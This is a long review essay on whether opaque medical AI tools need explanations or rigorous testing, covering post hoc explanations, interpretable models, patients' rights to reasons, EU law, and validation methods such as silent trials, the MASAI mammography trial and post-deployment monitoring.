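In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski find a gap in London's reasoning. They reconstruct it as a comparison in which drug knowledge and machine learning both rest on associations, owe little to theory and are opaque. They argue that trials work for drugs in spite of these properties, so sharing them gives no reason to expect that trials will work equally well for AI. They would still use the comparison as a source of research ideas, by asking what makes drug testing trustworthy and what the equivalent would be for software.

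Read this way, London's argument is quite demanding. It supports relying on opaque tools that have been tested roughly as drugs are, but gives much less support for relying on a device that reached the market because it resembled an older one.

### The charge of false understanding

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues object to post hoc explanations, not to opacity itself. They describe a common method in which a second, simpler model learns to imitate the opaque one by training on its predictions, not on patient outcomes. The opaque model still makes the decisions. A doctor who reads the simpler model may feel that she understands the tool better when she doesn't, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

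Babic and colleagues think explanations of opaque tools can do active harm. People turn fragments of an explanation into a neat story, which makes them overconfident. After an accident, an explanation that only approximates the real calculation could mislead investigators, especially if the tool chains together several opaque parts. And if regulators allowed only models with good enough explanations, developers would have to avoid some of the most accurate ones. Babic and colleagues would rather the FDA ask for well-designed clinical trials of at least some higher-risk devices.

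Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach much the same conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They caution against requiring explainability and regard thorough validation, on the developer's own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

The fullest reply comes from Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that these explanations do not reproduce the model's reasoning, but note that human experts' explanations often don't reproduce the experts' own reasoning either, and people rely on them anyway. They argue that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps someone use the tool. They cite an experiment in which radiologists using AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with heat maps than without,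 and another in which explanations helped people predict how changing a model's inputs would change its output.

These benefits are real, though the results for heat maps are mixed. In the JAMA experiment, heat maps did not clearly help clinicians resist a biased model. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study in which people reported about as much trust after explanations that contained no information, called "placebic" explanations, as after genuine ones.

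Holm (2023) offers a related defence in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, which is strictly false because it ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them. A simplified account of a neural network might be equally useful. But physicists know when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressure, while for now a doctor looking at a heat map usually can't tell whether it is misleading.

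The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users rerun a tool with altered inputs to see how its output changes. Hatherley and colleagues would count the ability to predict such changes as a kind of understanding. Both could accept a display that let the junior doctor enter a normal lactate and watch the sepsis risk fall from 40% to 15%. The display would be faithful because it would show what the tool actually did, without offering an explanation of why.

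### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, we should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. If an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and an interpretable one finds 85, choosing the interpretable model means missing five more cancers. Rudin denies that interpretability normally requires such a loss of accuracy, and the evidence varies considerably with the kind of data.

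For tables of meaningful measurements, such as age, blood pressure and past diagnoses, the evidence favours Rudin. The team that found the asthma pattern later compared its readable model with a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The readable model had an AUROC of 0.858 for predicting death from pneumonia, against 0.846 for the forest, and 0.783 against 0.767 for predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days. But the readmission model used almost 4,000 inputs. A person could look up any one of its curves but could not keep all of them in mind, so it was rather less interpretable than a score with seven items.

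Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Babic and colleagues expect a real loss of accuracy for scans and genetic sequences, but they do not test this. Rudin and colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and show the user the match. One such network was nearly as accurate as an ordinary one on photographs of birds. The user can see which patches the network matched but not why it counted them as similar, so part of the calculation remains opaque.

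No interpretable model does what a large language model does with free text. A hospital that insisted on interpretability would have to give up the task or split it into smaller ones, for example by using a language model to extract the facts from a record and a short published rule to choose the treatment.

An interpretable model may also perform more reliably in a new hospital. Blackman and Veerapen quote the argument that some opaque models score highly because they fit the benchmark data too closely, while building medical knowledge into a simpler model makes its performance more stable. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares post hoc explanation, reliabilism and interpretability by design. Grote considers the last most promising, because opacity matters mainly when it stops a tool from working in other settings or stops doctors and tools from working well together.

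It is uncertain whether people work better with readable models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Doctors might do better with a medical score, but these results are a reason not to assume that people will examine a model carefully just because they can read it. Readability may help most when a specialist has time to check the model before any patient depends on it.

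### What patients may ask

All these arguments concern whether a tool is right. Other writers think patients are owed reasons even when it is. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) start with questions a patient might ask: Why do you think I have this? What else did you consider? Did you follow the AI's advice, and why? My neighbour has the same symptoms, so why did her doctor say it was something else? (This is Søren Holm; Sune Holm made the comparison with the gas law.)

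Patients ask different questions about an AI diagnosis because they have different needs, according to Ploug and Holm. A list of feature scores answers hardly any of these questions. A patient facing a serious decision wants to know how certain the diagnosis is. One who expected a different diagnosis needs to hear why the doctor ruled it out, but most AI tools do not explicitly compare possible diagnoses. A patient who suspects something has gone wrong may want to know who made the tool and whether anyone checked it for racial bias. She may need a way to contest the result more than she needs an explanation, and in some cases that could mean a right to a second opinion.

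Sune Holm bases the duty to give reasons on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. He borrows the example of a tool that ranks removal of both breasts as the best treatment for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can list the side effects but cannot explain why the tool predicts a better result from this operation than from a smaller one. Telling the woman that the tool is very accurate gives her little to weigh. The tool may also have values built into it. A ranking based on years of life gained, for example, will serve her badly if she cares more about avoiding pain.

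Durán and Jongsma reply that problems like this arise because the tool offers only one option, not because it is opaque. The tool could rank several treatments, and the doctor could explain what each would mean for the patient without explaining the algorithm. They also note that doctors take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding the scanner.

Both sides seem right about different cases. If trials have compared the two operations, the doctor can give the woman reasons from those trials, and the tool's ranking has only prompted the conversation. But if the ranking is the only ground for preferring the larger operation, the doctor has no such reasons to give her. Opacity is therefore most troubling when existing medical knowledge doesn't support a tool's recommendation.

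A reliable prediction does not settle what a doctor should do, either. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a tool that accurately predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Two doctors who both want to be safe may respond differently, one giving antibiotics at once and the other waiting for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. They have the same prediction, and their choice depends on how they weigh the risk of infection against the risk of side effects.

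Even Babic and colleagues make an exception for fairness. They would want an interpretable model from the outset, even at some loss of accuracy, if a hospital used predicted kidney damage to decide who got one of its few dialysis machines. A patient who is denied a machine has a claim to know the rule and to know that the hospital applied it to everyone.

### Different questions under one word

Much of the quarrel comes from using "explanation" for answers to quite different questions.

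| Who is asking | Question | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Should I follow this result for this patient? | Error rates for similar patients, and the facts the tool used |
| Patient | Why this diagnosis and not another? | The doctor's own reasons, and how certain they are |
| Hospital | Will it work here, and next year? | Repeated local tests, and knowledge of what the tool depends on |
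| Developer | Why did it fail? | Feature attributions, and inspection of the model's workings |
| Person refused a scarce treatment | Did you treat me by the same rule as everyone else? | The rule itself |

London, like Ghassemi and colleagues, mostly addresses the hospital's question, which few methods answer better than testing, while Ploug and Holm address the patient's. Evidence that heat maps fail patients does not show that developers should stop using them, and a trial that satisfies a regulator may give a patient no useful information. Hildt similarly argues that the value of an explanation depends on the tool and how people use it.

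Even with better definitions, people would still disagree about a factual question, which is how often a tool that works well in five hospitals fails in a sixth. Understanding what such tools rely on adds little to safety if these failures are rare, but a good deal if they are common and could not have been predicted from test results. The record of Epic's first sepsis model favours the second possibility, although an inexpensive local test would also have revealed the problem.

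### Credit scores, criminal courts and the law

Rudin's case for interpretable models is perhaps strongest outside medicine. An algorithm produced three rules, short enough to memorise, that predict which criminal defendants will be arrested again within two years: men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. On records from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret commercial score. COMPAS was right only about two times in three on those records, although Durán and Jongsma call it "highly accurate" in a footnote. If a secret score does no better than three rules, defendants seem to gain nothing from the secrecy.

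European law has gone furthest in requiring explanations for credit decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not, since she could not be expected to follow it. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it would have to show them to a regulator or court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

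The ruling doesn't require an interpretable model. A company can rerun even an opaque model with different data to see how the score would have changed. The court's standard is therefore close to the display that Babic and Hatherley might agree on.

Most patients probably can't use this right against a diagnostic tool, because it covers only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. But the boundary is uncertain. In 2023 the same court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. If a doctor always followed a tool's score, her hospital might fall under the rule too.

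Ploug and Holm report that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which would include most medical AI, to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it properly. The user here is the hospital or doctor, not the patient. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that harm them, but only for a list of uses that includes emergency triage and excludes ordinary diagnostic devices.

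Some arguments apply both in medicine and in these fields. They include the regress of explanations, the weaknesses of post hoc methods, and the finding that simple models often do well on tabular data with meaningful variables. A wrong entry in someone's record can lead to the wrong criminal sentence, loan decision or diagnosis, and the person affected is well placed to spot the error if she can see what data the software used.

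The argument that testing can replace explanation is stronger in medicine than in lending or criminal justice. A biopsy will often show whether a tool read a scan correctly. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, so testing a tool on the remaining cases can overstate its accuracy. Medicine has the same problem whenever treatment changes the outcome, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma.

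Patients and hospitals also usually both want a correct diagnosis, whereas borrowers and lenders may want different things, and defendants and prosecutors certainly do. This shared goal makes it more reasonable for a patient to accept expert assurance she cannot check. But when a hospital or insurer uses a score to ration care, its interests may conflict with the patient's, as a lender's may with a borrower's, and this reason no longer applies.

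### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability, a newer line of research, might eventually make the choice between opaque and interpretable models less stark. Afroogh and colleagues define it as the attempt to identify how a model's components work together to produce its predictions. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, then alter them and check whether the output changes as expected.

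In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model, answered a diagnostic question. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and asked what other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. The researchers found activity inside the model corresponding to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the question had not mentioned it and the model had not yet named it. When they suppressed that activity, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

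This is better evidence than a written reason or a heat map, because the researchers predicted what a change would do if their account was right, and then made the change. Their account is still an approximation, because they traced the activity in a substitute network built to imitate the original. Their method also gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the questions they tried.

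In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues also used such methods to look for bias. They found that language models held information about a patient's gender mainly in their middle layers. Overwriting that information changed the patients the models described and the models' estimates of depression risk. Information about race was more spread out and harder to alter.

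In a second study that year, Ahsan and Wallace found a pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded both to "African American" and to "incarceration". Strengthening it raised the model's estimate of how likely a patient was to become belligerent. Suppressing such patterns reduced bias in simple tests but worked less well on realistic clinical tasks.

Afroogh and colleagues welcome this kind of work as technical analysis, but they want experts to establish whether a tool's outputs are true by testing and certifying it against real outcomes. The junior doctor would find a map of several thousand internal patterns no easier to use than the weights.

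A developer or regulator could make more use of inspection. Still, changing "he" to "she" in the notes and running the tool again is an easier way to learn whether gender affects a depression score. Inspection is most valuable when nobody has thought of which word to change. A tester might easily have missed the "incarceration" link, for example, but researchers found it in a general-purpose model, not in a product that a hospital was about to buy.

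## What tests can show that an unexplained tool is safe enough to use?

If the junior doctor cannot follow how the sepsis tool reaches its score, she needs evidence from tests to justify relying on it. London, who puts accuracy before explanation, co-wrote a paper on how to get this evidence, *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025). It points to a lack of evidence that tools perform well, fairly and safely in the particular hospitals that use them.

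Each kind of test checks a different assumption. A cautious hospital would use them in roughly the order below, starting with those that cannot affect a patient.

| Test | Assumption it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | The tool works outside the hospitals that supplied its training data | Whether it works here |
| Local validation | It works on this hospital's past patients | Whether it works on live data |
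| Silent trial | It works on live data, in time to be useful | What staff will do with the output |
| Error audit | Its errors do not fall mainly on one group or in one dangerous situation | Groups too small to measure |
| Trial with clinicians | Care is better when staff see the output | Other versions, staff and patients |
| Staged release | Ordinary use resembles the trial | Rare failures |
| Monitoring | The tool goes on working | Harm that nobody links to the tool |

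### Testing on old records

In external validation, researchers test the model on other hospitals' records without adjusting it further. A good result suggests that the model learned more than patterns specific to one hospital. But *From Algorithm to Bedside* points out that success at one outside hospital does not guarantee success at the next.

The researchers also have to decide which patients had sepsis. Billing codes, clinical criteria and doctors' judgement can each identify a different group, according to Patil, Jha and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*. The choice of scores matters too, because Epic's first model looked far better when researchers included scores from after doctors had begun to suspect infection. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends checking that the information a model relied on to perform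 well will still be available when the hospital most needs the model. In testing the invented alert, researchers would therefore count only the scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

Local validation repeats the test on the hospital's own past patients. Suppose the hospital runs the invented alert on last year's records, which include 100 cases of sepsis, and the alert finds 85 of them. That matches the brochure's figure of 85% sensitivity, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91%. The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of sepsis cases, so adding records of patients without sepsis would not narrow it.

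| Sepsis cases in the records | Cases found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 64% to 95% |
| 100 | 85 | 77% to 91% |
| 400 | 340 | 81% to 88% |

The hospital also needs to know how many alerts will be true, which depends on how common sepsis is among its patients. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 85%. The share of true alerts is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

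where prevalence is the share of patients who have sepsis. For 10,000 patients, this gives:

| Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 595 | 1,395 | 30% |
| 1% | 85 | 1,485 | 5% |
| 0.3% | 26 | 1,496 | 2% |

The figures in the first row are close to those at the Michigan hospital where researchers tested Epic's first model. Those in the last row are close to the figures for two children's emergency departments in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), where a vendor's model also performed worse than the vendor had reported. A tool that gives a tolerable number of false alarms on an adult ward could give far too many in a children's department, even if it were just as accurate there.

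Local validation can also reveal a fault that doesn't show up in an average. In the Swiss canton of St Gallen, Blum, Morant and colleagues ran a commercial cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms that radiologists had already read (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 23 for all machines, its overall sensitivity was 84%. But of the cancers that screening had found, it missed 2 of 62 on Siemens machines and 12 of 33 on Philips machines. With the Philips threshold lowered to 16, it still missed 8, and it would probably do worse on new images because the team chose that threshold using the same images. According to an executive at the software's maker, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that clinics may need a separate threshold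 for each machine, and may have to stop using the software on some.

### Running the tool in silence

Old records are more complete and accurate than live ones because, by the time a researcher extracts them, late laboratory results have arrived and staff have corrected some mistakes. A tool in live use has only the data that has reached the computer so far. In a silent trial, the hospital tests the tool on this live data but hides the output from the staff treating the patients.

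Running a tool silently in clinics can reveal problems that testing it on old cases misses. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammogram reader on 115,973 old cases from five British screening services. The software found more cancers than the first human reader but had a slightly lower specificity. They then ran it silently on 9,266 women at 12 sites across two London services. After about two weeks, the software was marking 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team changed the threshold, the software's rates for the rest of the trial were 6.7% and 10%.

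The software still ranked the images well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both old and new cases. The problem was the threshold, which the team had set using images from about 2016, while the trial began in late 2023. In the old cases, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become more selective over those years. If the services had started using the software with the original threshold, radiologists would have had to review images from many more healthy women.

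Sometimes a silent trial shows that a tool is not ready. *The silent trial* describes a model for finding obstructed kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The team traced the failure to changes in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. They discovered the failure without understanding the model, but to repair it they had to investigate what the model depended on.

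Not every tool gets much worse. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest decline for a model that predicts death after surgery. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system built on language models that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system did somewhat worse in three months of silent use than on old notes. It agreed with human reviewers about severity in 62% of 884 notes.

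Silent trials also test whether a tool's data connections work. *P-WIN deployment* reports that the software's requests for patient data sometimes failed during a 90-day trial in a children's intensive care unit. Only 4% of its alerts were true, so staff would have had to assess about 25 children for each one who was deteriorating. That rate was still significantly better than that of the unit's existing warning tool.

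What a hospital learns from a silent trial depends on what it measures. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported accuracy statistics, but far fewer checked the tool's outputs against what clinicians established about the patient at the time. These trials have no formal guidelines. The review's researchers want silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt a tool, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

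The hospital with the hypothetical alert would need to run it for a year, with scores hidden from staff, to see another 100 cases of sepsis. A month would be enough to count the alerts, find missing data and check whether scores arrive in time. Because nobody acts on hidden scores, the trial cannot show how staff will respond to them. But the tool also cannot change the outcomes it is predicting, so the results are easier to interpret than those measured once staff can see the scores.

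### Which errors, and whose?

Two tools with the same sensitivity can differ greatly in safety. Suppose the hospital looks up the 15 septic patients the hypothetical alert missed and finds that 9 had no lactate result. Only 10 of all 100 septic patients lacked one, so the alert missed 9 of those 10.

| | Sepsis cases | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate result available | 90 | 84 | 93% |
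| No lactate result | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The hospital now knows that a low score means almost nothing until the lactate result arrives. It could hide the score until then without knowing the formula. This kind of error audit involves reading the individual cases behind the average and sorting them by patient group and type of failure.

Doctors in Birmingham ran mammogram-reading software silently for eight months. According to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology* (2024), they reviewed cases where the software and the human readers disagreed. They recorded each woman's age and breast density, the type and size of the abnormality, and the make of the machine.

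Audits by patient group often have too few cases in some groups. In the old British mammograms, women of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers, too few for a firm conclusion. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a fair test needs 150 to 200 cancers detected by screening in each group, but their silent trial had 73 in total. Measuring the hypothetical sepsis alert's sensitivity in one group to within 5 percentage points would require about 200 sepsis cases in that group. If the group accounts for a tenth of the hospital's cases, collecting that many will take 20 years.

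Rare failures are even harder to test for. Suppose staff use the tool 300 times without a serious failure. If each use is independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so a 1% failure rate is still compatible with the clean record. A hospital that scores 2,500 patients a year could therefore have 25 serious failures a year after such a trial. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n uses without a failure is 3/n, so the hospital would need 3,000 such uses to bring the limit down to one in 1,000.

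The uses must also be independent. If the 300 uses were ten scores for each of 30 patients, and the tool tends to be either right every time or wrong every time about a given patient, the limit is closer to 10%. The calculation also assumes someone would have noticed any failure.

### Does care improve when staff see the output?

The most direct test is to compare patients whose clinicians have the tool with patients whose clinicians do not, preferably assigning them at random. Measuring accuracy is not enough, because staff may ignore a good alert or follow a bad one. Randomised trials are rare. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* cites a survey that found 1,048 studies of language models in real clinical settings, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

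Many hospitals instead compare results before and after they introduce a tool. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced Epic's deterioration score. In the two children's emergency departments, the average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes. These results are encouraging, but staffing, treatments or the mix of patients may also have changed. Hospitals also tend to introduce a sepsis tool with training and new procedures, which could help even if the score were useless.

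### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, or MASAI, gives some of the best evidence for any clinical AI tool. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists according to its risk and marked suspicious areas for them. The radiologists could see the marks but could not trace how the software's neural network had arrived at them.

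The researchers checked safety before the trial was complete. Their interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), covered the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, which was reasonable evidence that the software was not making screening worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports final detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0, with 44% less reading for radiologists.

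Finding more cancers does not necessarily help, because some would never have harmed the woman. The main outcome was therefore interval cancer, which is cancer that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported those results after the follow-up ended.

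| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In this non-inferiority trial, the researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the rate with standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed narrowly. The difference could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as fewer missed cancers (82 against 93).

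The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it reflects the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the extra detections would have raised it to about 78% even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers. The European panel thinks the additional cancers represent a real benefit, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but a clear fall in interval cancers would have been stronger evidence.

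Even with these reservations, MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can rely on a tool whose results it cannot explain. The trial provided evidence that a better heat map could not have, because it measured what happened to women over two years, in ordinary screening, with radiologists free to disagree with the software.

However, the MASAI trial took place in only one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. American screening mostly uses one reader, so there is usually no second reader whose work the AI could save. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, says in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that American screening needs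 more direct research.

The software has also changed. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the proportion hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

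Individual women's scores changed more than these averages suggest. Among all 937 cancers, 81 rose to the highest score with the new version and 35 fell below it. In a programme that gave a second reader only to women with the highest score, those 35 women would have lost the second reader. The update still looks like an improvement overall, but nobody has run a trial like MASAI on it, and Larsen and colleagues found no gain for interval cancers, which were MASAI's main outcome.

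### Releasing the tool in stages

Even after a successful trial, a hospital can limit harm from unexpected problems by introducing the tool in one ward first. Staff there learn who receives the alerts and what to do if the software fails, and they report problems before other wards depend on it. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation in North Carolina took this approach with a tool that predicts when adult patients will deteriorate. The tool went live in May 2025 after a successful prospective validation, and Duke was still rolling it out across its hospitals in April 2026.

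*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends piloting AI agents, which can take actions as well as give advice, under conditions where a person approves each important step, the software has limited permissions, and staff have tested a fallback.

A pilot provides little evidence of accuracy. If a ward has ten cases of sepsis in three months, the invented alert should miss one or two, while a poor tool with a sensitivity of 60% should miss about four. With so few cases, a hospital could not reliably tell the two tools apart. Enthusiasts also often run pilot wards, with the developers close at hand, so problems may appear only when the tool reaches a ward whose staff did not ask for it.

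### Monitoring a tool that changes what it measures

A tool's performance can drift for many reasons, such as the London services' change of machines. Staff can catch some signs quickly by counting alerts, missing inputs and delays every day, and a sudden change in any of them is a reason to look closer. *Validation is not enough* reports that such signals accompanied a gradual decline in four clinical systems. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs, often worsened first. The paper describes its contribution as conceptual and methodological, so it is weak evidence of how common this pattern is.

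The most important outcomes take longer to learn. A hospital may know within days whether a patient had sepsis, but the MASAI researchers had to wait two years to count interval cancers. Hospitals never learn of some outcomes because the patient goes elsewhere.

Successful treatment can also make a tool look less accurate than it is. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis and the invented alert identifies 85 of them. Doctors treat the infection early, and 20 of the 85 never develop sepsis. The records will show 80 cases, of which the tool found 65. Its measured sensitivity falls from 85% to 81%, and the 20 alerts that helped doctors prevent sepsis look like false alarms. If the vendor retrains the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are safe, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma. Comparing wards that have the tool with similar wards still without it would help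 to separate the tool's errors from its successes.

Monitoring also has to include patients for whom no alert appeared, because staff report few of the cases the tool misses. Karraz and Shahin (2026) write in *MDEF-AI* that even when staff do report a case, the report may record only a human omission and not mention AI. The hospital therefore has to start from a list of patients who had sepsis and check what the tool did for each.

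Clinicians' feedback is easier to collect, and for language models it may be the only quick measure. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed a language-model system in a hospital's electronic records for 4.5 months and used clinicians' feedback to judge whether they accepted each answer. This can show whether clinicians find the answers useful but not whether the answers are right, since a convincing error would count as a success.

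A hospital should decide in advance which results will lead it to investigate. Suppose it reviews all of its sepsis cases each quarter, about 25 in total. The table shows how often different rules would trigger an investigation, depending on the tool's true sensitivity.

| Investigate if the tool missed at least | True sensitivity 85% | 75% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 25 | 16% | 62% | 97% |
| 7 of 25 | 7% | 44% | 93% |
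| 8 of 25 | 3% | 27% | 85% |

With a limit of eight, a good tool would cause a needless investigation about once in ten years, and the hospital would probably catch a drop to 60% within one quarter. But a drop to 75% would typically go unnoticed for most of a year. A stricter limit would catch it sooner but would cause more false alarms about the tool itself. Weekly figures from a screening programme are even noisier, because so few of the women screened have cancer.

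Vendor updates need a different approach because the hospital knows when they happen. Before switching, it can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases and read the cases where the answers differ. The comparison of the two Transpara versions did this on a large scale. For language models, changing the instructions or the documents the model uses can matter as much as changing the model itself, and the pathology paper recommends considering a new validation after any of these changes.

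Finally, someone needs the authority to turn the tool off. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system whenever required inputs are missing or performance falls outside preset limits, and having a procedure for returning to the previous version. The hospital might suspend the invented alert at once if the laboratory feed fails, and withdraw it if an investigation confirms a sensitivity below 75%. Staff must still be able to find sepsis without it. These rules seem sensible, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their tools in practice.

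### Can the tool say when it is unsure?

A tool that could detect when its results were likely to be wrong would need less outside checking. Some tools report a measure of uncertainty with each result, and some abstain, or withhold the result, when uncertainty is high. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several copies of a model and measure how much their results disagree. Another is to measure how much the patient differs from the patients in the training data.

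Abstention can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose the invented alert abstains on 20 of 100 septic patients and finds 72 of the other 80. The vendor could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 90% by counting only those 80, although the alert found only 72% of all the septic patients. The hospital needs both figures and a plan for patients on whom the alert abstains.

These methods tend to be least reliable for patients unlike those the model learned from, who need them most. Copies of a model trained on the same data may agree because they all make the same mistake. In St Gallen, cancers typically scored 28 on Philips mammograms and 75 on Siemens ones. A radiologist would have taken a score of 28 as a sign that cancer was unlikely, but the score was low because the software was less able to read Philips images.

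Missing data can cause the same trouble. *Loud or Silent?* (2026) describes a test for models that combine several kinds of data, such as heart ultrasound and electrical tracings. The tester removes each kind in turn and records whether the model fails loudly, so that someone would notice, or silently. The model in the study depended more on the ultrasound, but silent failures were about as common whichever input was missing. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will fail more noticeably when it loses the more important input.

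A silent trial is a good way to test abstention. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using one to count how often a model receives data from patients it was not built for. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* says that hospitals need a set procedure for unusable scans and uncertain results. Some clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues may have taken withheld advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, so displaying "No result: call a doctor" would be safer than leaving a blank space.

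### Who can afford to test?

A teaching hospital might be able to run most of these tests, but a small hospital with 20 cases of sepsis a year could measure its tool's sensitivity only very roughly. Hospitals may also skip testing because they lack technical staff, underestimate the harm, have no financial reason to test, or believe it isn't required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025).

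Even preparing a test can be expensive. In STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025), the researcher Weissman says that IT teams must rebuild the connections feeding patient data into the model, because live data come from completely different sources than old records. Weissman adds that without a large investment, community hospitals struggle to prove that early alerts change decisions or outcomes.

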